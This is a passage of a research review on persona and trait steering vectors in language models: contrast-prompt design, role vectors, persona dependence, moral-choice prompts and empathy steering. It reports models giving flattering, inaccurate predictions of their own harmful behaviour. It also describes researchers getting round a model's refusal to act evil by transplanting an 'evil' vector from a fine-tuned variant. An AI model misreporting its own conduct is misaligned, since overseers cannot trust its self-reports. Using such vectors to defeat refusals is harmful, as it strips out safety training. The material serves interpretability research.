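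Other researchers have changed individual steps. Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked with base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. They replaced the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex and turned each question into a hypothetical about what Alex would do. (Description, dialogue and narration prompts all give working vectors, though each brings out different facets of the persona.) They also set the dose as a fraction of the typical activation length, the measure that Raj reports:

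h′ = h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here c is that fraction, μ is the typical activation length at the layer and ‖v‖ is the vector's own length.

*Persona Matters* (2026) compares averages over the response with averages over the prompt, and steers at about half the network's depth. *SYNC* (2026) also tests a vector fitted by training. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the vector until the model prefers answers that show the persona. This requires a training run for each persona. Which model writes the prompts seems to matter less, since *PERSONA* reports that small open models also wrote them well.

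The most consequential change is to the prompt used for contrast. *BILLY* (2025) builds vectors for professional roles. Since a role such as environmentalist has no obvious opposite, it compares each role with a neutral prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." The resulting vector captures the profession along with everything else that changes when a model plays a role instead of acting as a plain assistant.

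### What the instruction adds

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the first coordinate measures loyalty and the second measures how far the model has moved from its usual assistant manner. The plain assistant is at (0, 0), the loyal character is at (3, 4), and the disloyal character is at (−3, 6). The disloyal character's second coordinate is higher because disloyalty departs further from how an assistant normally behaves.

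| Contrast | Vector |
|---|---|
| Loyal character minus plain assistant | (3, 4) |
| Loyal character minus disloyal character | (6, −2) |

The first vector contains more role-play than loyalty. The second, which uses opposite characters, is much better, but it still contains some role-play because the loyal character is closer to the assistant than the disloyal one. Steering towards loyalty with this vector would also push the model towards its assistant manner, and an evaluator model could misclassify the extra warmth and helpfulness as loyalty.

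Real models have a strong direction of this kind. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, scaled up the pipeline to 275 roles, from editors and jesters to ghosts, in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered 240 questions in each role under five system prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. The direction along which the role vectors differed most ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to sober ones such as reviewers and consultants in all three models. The default assistant was very close to the sober end, within 3% of the full range, but near the middle on the other main directions.

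Steering confirmed that the direction affects role-play. Moderate steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on a role completely and stop describing themselves as AI. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits in place of roles and found a similar main direction, with traits like conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. The problem therefore extends beyond colourful characters. A vector for caution probably points partly towards the assistant and one for recklessness partly away from it, which may explain some of their effect on behaviour. A researcher could check for this by measuring the angle between a new trait vector and the assistant direction, or limit the effect by choosing two characters who are about equally unlike an assistant,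 such as a loyal gangster and a disloyal one.

### Occupational role vectors

*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, November 2026) measures how much of a role vector is specific to the role. It covers six occupations, including a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer, a professor of corporate law and a cashier, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the other roles' fields. For each question, the researchers subtracted the activation under the default prompt from the activation under the role prompt. They gave more weight to answers that expressed the role more fully, and gave the two groups of questions equal total weight. Without the questions from other fields, a "lawyer" vector might just represent legal topics.

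The vectors were consistent across 30 separate extractions, and each was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's. The vectors for the lawyer and the law professor, two different jobs in the same field, were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama.

Yet much of each vector was common to all six roles. The shared direction, which is the average of the six vectors, accounted for 36% to 76% of each vector's squared length in Qwen and 65% to 84% in Llama. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues think this is consistent with a general shift that comes with adopting any role, though they haven't identified it. The default condition kept Qwen's built-in identity line and the role prompt replaced it, so some of the shared part could come from the absence of that line.

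To compare the effects of the two parts, they added each one separately in Qwen. The whole vector raised the rate of successful answers by 22.8 percentage points, the role-specific part by 16.9 and the shared part by 4.4. The shared part is long but has little effect on how well the model plays the role. It could still affect things the scoring didn't cover, such as tone.

An answer counted as successful if it was coherent and got full marks for expressing the role. The researchers ran three checks on whether the gain was specific to the steered role. First, the evaluator model scored every answer against the guides for all six roles, since a general improvement in style should raise all six scores. Second, it picked which of the six roles an answer sounded like, with the intended role hidden. Third, they added a random vector of the same size. The table gives the setting with the clearest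 steering effect for each model, which was ordinary random sampling for Qwen and always choosing the most likely next token for Llama.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in success from steering | +22.8 points | +7.0 points |
| Gain on the role's own guide, minus the average gain on the other five | +24.7 points | +9.0 points |
| Role correctly identified without steering | 17.0% | 17.2% |
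| Role correctly identified with steering | 36.9% | 26.5% |
| Change in success from a random vector | +2.4 points | −0.9 points |

Guessing would identify the role 16.7% of the time, and neither random-vector result is distinguishable from zero. So in Qwen, the vector brings out the particular role. One weakness is that the same evaluator model scored the answers and identified the roles. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of Qwen answers without seeing the scores and agreed with the evaluator model about 78% of the time.

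In Llama the gain disappeared as soon as sampling was random. Llama's vectors passed nearly all the same geometric tests as Qwen's, so bad geometry doesn't explain this. The problem isn't specific to roles either, because a vector for answering in French, built the same way, gave clean French in 77% of Qwen's answers and in none of Llama's. The larger shared part of Llama's vectors may contribute. The researchers rescaled every vector to a fixed length, so if 84% of the squared length is shared, the role-specific part makes up only √0.16, or 40%, of the length of the push. With 36% shared, it would make up 80%. But this can't fully explain the failure, since larger doses didn't help Llama. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues did steer the same Llama model, using opposite prompts on the two sides, so the contrast with a default prompt could be the problem.

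Steering with a vector never clearly beat telling the model its role in the prompt. In Qwen, under ordinary sampling, the two methods performed about equally overall, but on questions from the role's own field the prompt succeeded 80.0% of the time and the vector 55.6%. In Llama, the prompt led by about 20 points.

Adding a small amount of the vector to the role prompt raised success by 5.0 to 7.8 points over the prompt alone in all five settings where the text stayed coherent enough. In Qwen, the whole gain came from questions outside the role's field, where success rose from 25.6% to 34.9%. A model playing a lawyer already sounds like one when answering a legal question, so the vector had more to add on other topics. However, the share of answers below the coherence threshold also rose, from 3.1% to 9.8%.

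The combination's advantage over the prompt alone didn't last through a long conversation. Over 30 turns in Qwen, the average role score fell from 2.62 to 2.21 out of 3 with the combination, and from 2.37 to 2.19 with the prompt alone. With only 18 conversations per condition, small differences at the end mean little. In Llama, the combination's effect faded at about the same rate as the prompt's.

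### A trait vector depends on the active persona

The pipeline usually extracts a trait vector while the model is in its default assistant role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) tests whether the vector changes when the model adopts a different persona, by prompting the model with various personas and extracting the trait vectors again under each one. The vectors changed materially, and the differences followed a consistent pattern across traits and personas. The direction for assertiveness, for example, depended on which persona was active.

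When two versions of a trait vector were less alike, steering with them produced different behaviour, and probes differed in how well they worked. A loyalty vector from the default assistant may therefore fail on a model playing a ruthless negotiator, where a developer might particularly want it to work.

However, the personas' sets of directions are not entirely separate. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and recorded which one it chose to do. They used these choices to calculate how strongly the model preferred each task, and trained a probe to predict the strength of that preference from the activations. They did all of this with the default assistant, then applied the same probe to other personas.

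An evil persona was the hardest test because its preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, its predictions should also have correlated negatively with the evil persona's preferences. Instead the correlation was +0.24, which is weak but in the right direction. The probe beat the corresponding baseline for every persona tested.

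Steering with the direction transferred across personas better than reading from it did. The researchers added the direction at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at those describing the other. Across six personas, going from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive raised the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95%. Steering could also make a persona choose a task that went against its prompt, which suggests that the direction did not simply make the model follow the prompt more closely.

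In open-ended answers, though, the same vector had different effects on different personas. Adding it made the evil persona more evil but didn't measurably change how evil the assistant was. The vector seems to represent something like "what this character favours", which depends on the active persona. Vectors for altruism or caution could have the same problem, so it would be sensible to test them under several personas.

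Building a direction from many personas may also make it more robust. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had a small Llama model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They found the three directions along which the characters differed most, then trained deception probes on the activation's coordinates along those directions instead of the full activation. These probes usually did better than ordinary ones on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, though some did worse on the training dataset. Discarding most of the activation seems to remove details specific to one dataset. Mahadik and Skapars did not test whether these directions would also steer the model better.

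### When the model stops following the perspective

All of this assumes that the model can take the requested perspective. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) shows that further training can destroy this ability. Post-training is the stage in which developers teach a model which answers to prefer. The study isolates one part of this stage by training models towards one side of a disagreement about values.

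The questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as choosing between individual autonomy and loyalty to one's group, or between a fixed plan and flexibility. In the main test, the prompt stated a decision principle, such as prioritizing personal choice, and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the matching answer for each of the two opposing principles, so a model that always chose the same side would score zero.

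The researchers also tested recognition by asking the model which of the two answers matched a stated principle, regardless of its own preference. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1 on questions it had not been trained on. The averages cover two models for each of the six value disagreements, one trained towards each side.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After added recognition training |
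|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side when given no principle | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises the matching answer for both principles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows both principles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

The first row shows the intended effect of the training, and the third shows a side effect that extended to topics the researchers had left out of the training, such as work and family. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 showed the same pattern. It also appeared with another training method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's ability to follow both principles stayed above 80% under the weakest pressure but fell below 25% under the strongest.

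Refusal explains little of the lost ability to follow a principle. On most of the questions where a model failed to follow a principle, it also failed to recognise which answer the principle called for. Training it to recognise the matching answers restored both abilities and left its default preference mostly unchanged. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may just come from practice on a closely related task.

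The trained models took the requested perspective much better in free text than in multiple choice. When they had to argue in their own words for the side opposed to their training, an evaluator model's rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, on a scale where 7 is full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral. The same models almost never picked that side's answer from two options. This favours the persona-vector pipeline, which uses free-text answers, over contrast pairs that end in an answer letter. When the answer is only a letter, a model could process the words of the principle without adopting the perspective, and the resulting vector would mostly reflect the wording.

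These training runs were deliberately one-sided, so the figures are not estimates for commercial models, which train on many values at once. In a second experiment with opinion survey questions, even the untrained model followed both of two opposing political groups on only 46% of questions, compared with 88% for cultural principles. One-sided training lowered the 46% to 31%.

A model that won't take a perspective can also stop the pipeline. When Zeng and colleagues told gpt-oss-20b to be evil, it refused, so they had no positive examples from which to compute a vector. They instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model, which then expressed the trait, although some refusals still appeared in its written reasoning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and other traits from early checkpoints of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter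 model with public training records. The vectors still steered the finished chat model, even though some came from the first 0.22% of its initial training. A direction can evidently survive training that changes how the model responds to prompts, but nobody appears to have tried the method on models like those of Dierking and colleagues, which had lost the ability to follow one side.

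## Asking the model to choose as a person would

A person-choice prompt describes a situation and asks the model to choose an act, such as reporting a friend or staying silent. It doesn't ask whether the model approves of an act, as the prompts behind judgement-based moral vectors do, and it doesn't need to give the model a loyal character to play. Its weakness is that researchers often treat three different questions as one.

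| Question | Example with the theft | What the answer reflects |
|---|---|---|
| What do people do? | Would most people in the witness's place report the friend? | The model's beliefs about people |
| What would the model do as a person in the situation? | You are Sam, and you saw your best friend steal. Do you report it? | The model's choice while playing a person |
| What does the model itself do? | The model is sorting a user's files and finds evidence of a theft. Does it tell anyone? | The model's own behaviour |

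The answers can all differ. A model might predict that most people protect their friends, but it might report the friend when it plays Sam and say nothing about the user's files.

### What people do and what the model says it does

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compares two of these questions with a question about rightness. In this study, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a friend for burglary but predicted that people wouldn't. Every prompt describes someone witnessing a crime, where the person involved "happens to be" a stranger, a friend or someone else. A question follows, such as "Do you report it in that situation?", and the model answers yes or no and gives a reason.

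| Level | Severity, for assault | Closeness of the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shoving someone during an argument | Stranger |
| 2 | Hitting someone once and causing a bruise | Colleague, neighbour or distant acquaintance |
| 3 | Punching someone repeatedly and leaving visible injuries | Close, best or longtime friend |
| 4 | Beating someone until they have fractures and need hospital care | Parent, sibling or child |

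The other crimes were fraud and burglary. Three crimes, three descriptions of each and three phrases for each relationship give 27 prompts per question for each combination of severity and closeness. The 16 combinations and three questions bring the total to 1,296 prompts.

On average, the models predicted that people would report in about half of cases, compared with more than 90% for the questions about what was right and about "you". Reporting generally became more common as the crime got worse and less common as the culprit got closer.

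The reasons the models gave also changed. The researchers counted words from a published dictionary that links vocabulary to moral values. When o3-mini was asked what was right in the case of the burglar friend, 60% of the moral words in its answers were about fairness and none were about loyalty. When it was asked what people would do, 67% were about loyalty and none were about fairness. Across the models, loyalty words were more common in the predictions about people than in the judgments about what was right, and more common in reasons for staying silent than in reasons for reporting.

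Part of the pattern may come from the dictionary. Its loyalty list includes "family", which is hard to avoid when the culprit is a sibling, so loyalty words would become more common with closeness even if the reasoning stayed the same. The comparison between questions is safer because the scenarios are identical. A trained classifier that scores whole texts gave similar results, although its scores could also depend on such words.

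The study includes a small human check, but it doesn't show whether the predictions about people are accurate. Its four annotators judged whether someone *should* report the crime in each of 80 scenarios, not whether people would. All four agreed in 61% of cases. The models ranked the scenarios much as the annotators did, with an average rank correlation of 0.94, but the average error in the reporting rate was 0.227 or 0.254 (the paper gives both figures).

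The question about "you" is also ambiguous. The witness in the story is "someone", so "you" could mean the model as an AI or the model in the witness's place. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to this question only 82% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the other two. A prompt that makes the model the witness would remove the ambiguity, but the study didn't include one.

The gap between the questions also varies with the model. The researchers tested four versions of OLMo that differed in size and post-training, and the predicted rate at which people report ranged from 11% to 78%. One version gave a higher rate of reporting when asked what people do (75%) than when asked what is right (58%). Steering requires access to a model's activations, so a researcher would need an open model such as OLMo and should measure the gap in that model first.

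### How well models predict people

If the model's idea of what people do is wrong, a vector built from it will be a poor guide to how people show the trait. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested models' ideas of what people do against 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. They compared 120 pairs of open models, each pairing a base model with an aligned (post-trained) model from the same developer.

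In the games, players bargained over a sum of money, decided whether to trust a seller, negotiated a price, or played one of two repeated matrix games, in which both players choose at once and a table gives the payoffs. The researchers gave each model the rules and the game so far, then compared the probabilities of the possible next words. If "accept" had a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.2, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The model whose predictions correlated better with people's decisions won the comparison.

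| Setting | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 to 22 in games with several rounds, but aligned models won in one-shot games and lotteries. The same reversal appeared within games. Aligned models won the first round of bargaining by 61 to 32, then lost the later rounds by 82 to 4. These counts leave out pairs in which neither model predicted well or one rarely produced a valid answer, so the bargaining totals are below 120.

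Shapira and colleagues think that alignment moves predictions towards behaviour that people approve of. This makes predictions more accurate when people behave as theory recommends, but less accurate when they retaliate, bluff or hold a grudge. In the one-shot games, aligned models' predictions were closer than base models' to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. The correlations with it were 0.41 for aligned models, 0.28 for base models and 0.62 for people's own choices. One-shot games are also common in textbooks, which may have helped the aligned models. A general loss of ability can't explain the results, because the aligned models would then have done worse everywhere.

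Rewording the prompt didn't help. In bargaining and negotiation, base models still won 105 to 3 when the prompt told the model to predict what a human would do, and 100 to 6 when it described a selfish player. Adding "answer as a real person would, even if it's unkind" therefore won't fix the problem.

A bias in the model's predictions matters for a steering vector if it differs between the two sides of the contrast pair. Suppose that 80% of people cooperate with a partner who has been fair and 20% with one who has cheated. If an aligned model predicts 90% and 30%, both predictions are 10 points too high and the difference is still 60 points. If it predicts 80% and 50%, because it expects people to be more forgiving than they are, the difference falls to 30 points. Activations need not follow these percentages exactly, but in the second case the vector could under-represent retaliation and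 contain more of what people approve of.

The risk is greatest for traits that depend on a shared past, such as loyalty and forgiveness. A single question about a friend's theft has no earlier rounds, so it may resemble the one-shot games, where aligned models did well. For a story with a history of favours and betrayals, it might be better to extract the vector from the base model and add it to the aligned one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed that vectors from early training can steer a finished chat model, but this method appears to be untested for predictions about people.

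### Putting the model in the person's place

The other kind of person-choice prompt makes the model a participant. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) looks for implicit bias in models' decisions. It gives the model a name, a persona and a situation, then asks, for example, "Do you choose to evacuate or stay?" For models that only complete text, the prompt ends with "I choose to", so the next words state the act. The end of this prompt could also be a good place to read the activation, since the model is about to choose without first giving a verdict.

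Giving the model a name can change its choice, though. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4.1 chose between a partner of average appearance who earned $90,000 and a very attractive one who earned $70,000. It chose the attractive partner when it was named Peter and the one with the higher income when it was named Kate. It explained Kate's choice in terms of compatibility and didn't mention gender. Both prompts in a contrast pair should therefore use the same name, and the set of pairs should include many names.

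Simply telling a model to act as a person seems to do little. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 published experiments on people and ran them with ten models. They scored how far the models and the original participants agreed on whether each effect existed and in which direction. Compared with giving no role, telling the model to act as a human participant lowered this score in eight of the ten models, though by less than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding demographic details raised the score above the no-role level in six models, and adding a backstory did so in seven.

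The sizes of the effects matched much less well. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.29 for agreement in size, where 1 is perfect. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found something similar in shopping decisions. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than for practical reasons. But calling the purchase a special treat raised premium choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card raised them by only 36%, although similar changes have large effects on people. A contrast pair can still work if the effect is the wrong size, as long as it goes in the right direction.

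### Steering altruism and forgiveness in games

*Persona Vectors in Games* tests whether steering changes what a model chooses as well as what it writes. The researchers built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B with the persona-vector pipeline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping co-workers, and Qwen answered each one under five altruistic and five self-interested instructions. The altruistic instructions told it to emphasise helping others even if that meant personal sacrifice, and the self-interested ones told it to protect its own time and money. The researchers then used choices to test the vector built from these perspective prompts.

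In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a dose of 3. Positive doses also made its offers more generous in two other games about dividing money. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at a dose of −3 and almost never at 3, while "kind" went from almost never without steering to 1.1 times per answer at 3.

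Steering away from altruism worked less well. The model became slightly more selfish down to a dose of −2, but beyond that its offers rose again in two of the games. Its unsteered answers were already about as self-interested as those under the self-interested instructions, so there was less room for change. But it was still giving away $15, so that can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction.

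The model's words and choices didn't always change together. In one game, the model decides how much to pay back to the other player after costing them $100. Between doses of 0 and 5, the altruism rating given by the evaluator model tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%.

Positive steering for forgiveness raised the forgiveness rating of the model's words in every game, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the vector worked. In the trust game, any money the model sends to the other player triples, and the other player decides how much to return. When the other player had returned nothing before, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. The unsteered model was more likely to sympathise with the other player and consider the possible gains.

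The instructions may be partly responsible. They mostly tell the model what to emphasise, recommend or advocate, so most of the text used to build the vector is advice. Such a vector could easily capture how a forgiving person talks rather than how one chooses. Building it from games, and only from pairs in which the model gives more on the altruistic side, would tie it more closely to choices. Sauter and Schirmer's weighting by changes in the answer works on a similar principle.

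The researchers also separated the model's own behaviour from its beliefs about others. They built "expectation" vectors from instructions to assume other people are generous or selfish, or forgiving or unforgiving. Then they reversed the games so that the model predicted how much the other player would give. The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the ordinary altruism and forgiveness vectors did, and more often in the intended direction. Qwen therefore seems to represent its own generosity at least partly separately from other people's.

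This is the most direct evidence that the choice of question matters for steering. A vector built from "Would most people report the friend?" might make the model predict more loyalty from people without making its own choices more loyal. The paper compares the two kinds of vector only on predictions, so it doesn't show whether an expectation vector changes how much the model gives. It also tests only one small model, and the same evaluator model filtered the training answers, rated the results and extracted the choices from the text.

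### Whether stated principles predict choices

A model's stated principles, like its answers to personality questionnaires, often predict its choices poorly. Gu and colleagues put 23 general questions about principles to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then gave them specific choices that tested the same principles. On average, the probability of following a principle changed by 0.37 in GPT-4.1 and 0.36 in Gemini. For principles of reciprocity, the changes were 0.62 and 0.29.

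Some of this gap may come from the change of question. One general question was whether people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when choosing a partner, whereas the model made the specific choices as Peter or Kate. A model could believe that people generally put looks first and still choose differently as Kate without contradicting itself. Other general questions were about what people should do, which makes them judgement prompts.

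The answer options can change the result just as much. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, for each of 24 models, first by having the model compare the values in the abstract, two at a time, and then by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both tests, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. Letting it answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons raised the correlation to about 0.7, because the ranking then used only the comparisons in which the model had a clear preference.

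When the dilemmas allowed the same answers, the correlation was close to zero or negative for many models because they rarely chose a side. So a forced choice can produce a preference where the model has hardly any. Giving a model its own stated ranking as a system prompt didn't reliably make its choices follow the ranking, and made the match worse in the Claude models. For a steering vector, it would be sensible to keep only dilemmas in which the model makes the same choice under several wordings.

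Self-ratings predict behaviour better when they are about the exact behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared ratings on broad personality traits with ratings such as how carefully the model intends to play a particular card game. The broad ratings predicted almost nothing, much as *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had found for sycophancy and risk-taking. The specific ratings did better, but often only when the rating and the task were in the same conversation:

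| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The self-ratings for sycophancy were fairly stable between conversations, but the behaviour wasn't. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the earlier questions and answers had influenced the behaviour. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-ratings and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. Giving the models personas made their self-ratings more consistent but didn't restore the correlation. A researcher should therefore put self-ratings and choices in separate conversations, or the activations may partly reflect the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers.

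A model's statements about itself may not describe that model in particular. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) prompted 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, including tests of sycophancy and lying under pressure. Predictions made from a description of the situation had a correlation of 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour, and showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. Asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave gave a higher correlation of 0.28, and averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35.

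The one clear effect of the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The high reporting rates for "you" in the whistleblower study may therefore reflect how a good AI assistant is supposed to behave more than what those models would do.

The reason a model gives for a choice is also only partly reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between drugs, policies or software products with four attributes, such as safety and durability. They used past choices to estimate how much weight a model gave each attribute. These weights predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute the model named as most important was the one with the most estimated influence only 61% of the time. The model's choices are therefore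 a better basis for labelling contrast pairs than its explanations.

However, choices in one setting don't necessarily predict behaviour in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict their choices in the last round of several games, when they no longer had to plan ahead. The two differed most consistently on the model's own payoff. This is a particular problem for altruism, which depends on how much a model will give up for someone else.

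*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found an even larger gap. The researchers asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and used the answers to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better text 77% of the time, so they were able to improve their work. A vector that makes a model choose the altruistic option could likewise fail to increase the effort it puts into helping someone.

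## Asking the model to weigh practical priorities

A priority prompt sets the trait against a task goal, a cost, a delay or a risk. A model can describe loyalty as admirable, play a loyal character and predict that people are loyal without having to make this trade-off. In the theft example, the prompt might include the owner's offer of $500 for the thief's name, so the witness would give up $500 by staying silent.

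The main advantage of this design is that it can measure how strong a trait is. A researcher can raise the reward step by step until the model's choice switches. If one model names the friend for $200 and another does so only at $5,000, the second is more loyal by this measure, even if both endorse loyalty equally when asked. A vector that strengthens loyalty should raise the switching price. A vector that mainly adds warm words, as the altruism vector partly did in games, might not change it. If both prompts in a contrast pair contain the same trade-off, the part of the activation that reflects weighing it should largely cancel out.

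Priority prompts have their own confounds. If the prompt makes one side of the trade-off the model's task, the model may choose that side simply because it is following instructions. It may also pick whichever option comes first. A very large or very small reward can produce the same answer almost every time and hide any change in the trait.

### Empathy against a task

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) defines empathy in action as a model's willingness to depart from a requested goal to meet a need, even if it then does worse at that goal. The study uses five scenarios from a game-based benchmark: Food Delivery, The Listener, The Maze, The Protector and The Duel. In The Protector, the model is collecting coins when it comes across someone being harassed. The Listener involves a suicidal person.

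Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of responses to these scenarios under two system prompts. One prompt described an assistant that values human wellbeing and puts compassion first even when it conflicts with efficiency. The other described a task-focused assistant that treats everything in the scenario "as variables to be optimized". Cadile ran the responses through three small models, averaged the activations over each text, computed a difference in means from 35 pairs, and scaled it to length 1.

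The remaining 15 pairs were used to test detection. The detection score below is the probability that a random empathic text scores higher than a random task-focused one, so guessing would give 0.5. The gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The success rates are averages over the three scenarios that Cadile used for steering, and the last column is the largest dose divided by the gap.

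| Model and layer | Detection score | Gap | Steering success | Largest dose | Dose ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, layer 12 | 1.000 | 5.20 | 67% | 20 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 16 | 1.000 | 12.34 | 75% | 20 | 1.6 |
| Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 100% (positive doses only) | 10 | 10.1 |

Detection was nearly perfect, but the texts were probably easy to tell apart. Cadile also scored them with 100 random directions, whose detection scores averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the two groups of texts had been alike, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 0.11. The groups therefore differ enough that even some random directions separate them. Deleting 41 words such as "empathy" and "compassion" didn't lower the score, which rules out those words as the explanation, but differences in tone and structure could still explain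 it.

In a harder test, Phi-3 wrote 12 new responses, and people rated their empathy from 0 to 2. The Phi-3 direction's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.71, but the Qwen and Dolphin directions' scores for the same responses correlated at −0.06 and 0.18. Cadile attributes this to each model storing empathy in its own coordinates. That seems unlikely, because the three models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so each direction can only score its own model's activations. The Qwen and Dolphin directions may instead reflect something specific to the original texts, although 12 responses are too few to be sure.

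All 12 responses had negative scores on the Phi-3 direction, though the empathic ones were less negative than the rest. Cadile suggests that the direction measures "absence of task focus" rather than empathy. The negative signs alone are weak evidence for this, since zero has no special meaning on this scale. In the invented loyalty example, even the disloyal activations scored above zero. The system prompts are a better reason to suspect it, because they change empathy and task focus together.

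Steering changed what the models wrote. At a dose of −10 in The Protector, Qwen wrote that its priority was still the coins. At a dose of 10, it wrote that it would step in to help the victim. Dolphin's answers became more empathic in 94.4% of tests with positive doses, but negative doses produced empty answers, fragments of code or one word repeated over and over. Dolphin is a version of Llama whose developers removed its safety training. Cadile suggests that safety training makes models more robust to steering, but notes that one model without it isn't enough to establish this.

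A simpler explanation is the size of the doses. Dolphin's largest dose was ten times the natural gap between its empathic and task-focused texts, compared with less than four times in the other two models. Many models would probably break down under a dose that large. But dose size doesn't explain why only the negative direction did so much damage.

In The Listener, steering succeeded only half the time in Qwen and Phi-3. Cadile describes this as resistance in a situation where safety matters, but the models' responses were already very empathetic before steering, so positive doses could add little.

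### Empathy in supportive text

Empathy can also mean how a response comforts someone when there is no competing task. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had asked for support online. They distinguished emotional reactions, which acknowledge a feeling; interpretations, which show an understanding of the situation; and explorations, which invite the person to say more. For each type, they computed a difference in means between 100 replies with it and 100 without it.

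They then steered three models, with classifiers scoring each component from 0 to 2. At layer 15, a dose of 1 raised the intended score for every vector in every model. Other scores moved as well, as these changes in Qwen2.5-7B show:

| Vector | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | +0.100 | 0.000 | +0.115 |
| Interpretations | −0.105 | +0.160 | +0.090 |
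| Explorations | −0.015 | −0.020 | +0.120 |

The vector for emotional reactions raised explorations slightly more than it raised emotional reactions. The angles between the vectors show part of this overlap. The vectors for emotional reactions and explorations were almost at right angles in all three models (cosines of 0.08 to 0.13). The vectors for explorations and interpretations pointed partly in opposite directions (−0.45 to −0.53), perhaps because a reply that asks a question often does so instead of offering an interpretation.

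An evaluator model, GPT-5-mini, largely confirmed the results for emotional reactions and explorations. It found no gain in interpretations for Qwen, although it had already rated Qwen's unsteered replies 1.78 out of 2. Four handwritten prompts didn't isolate a component either, and mostly changed several at once.

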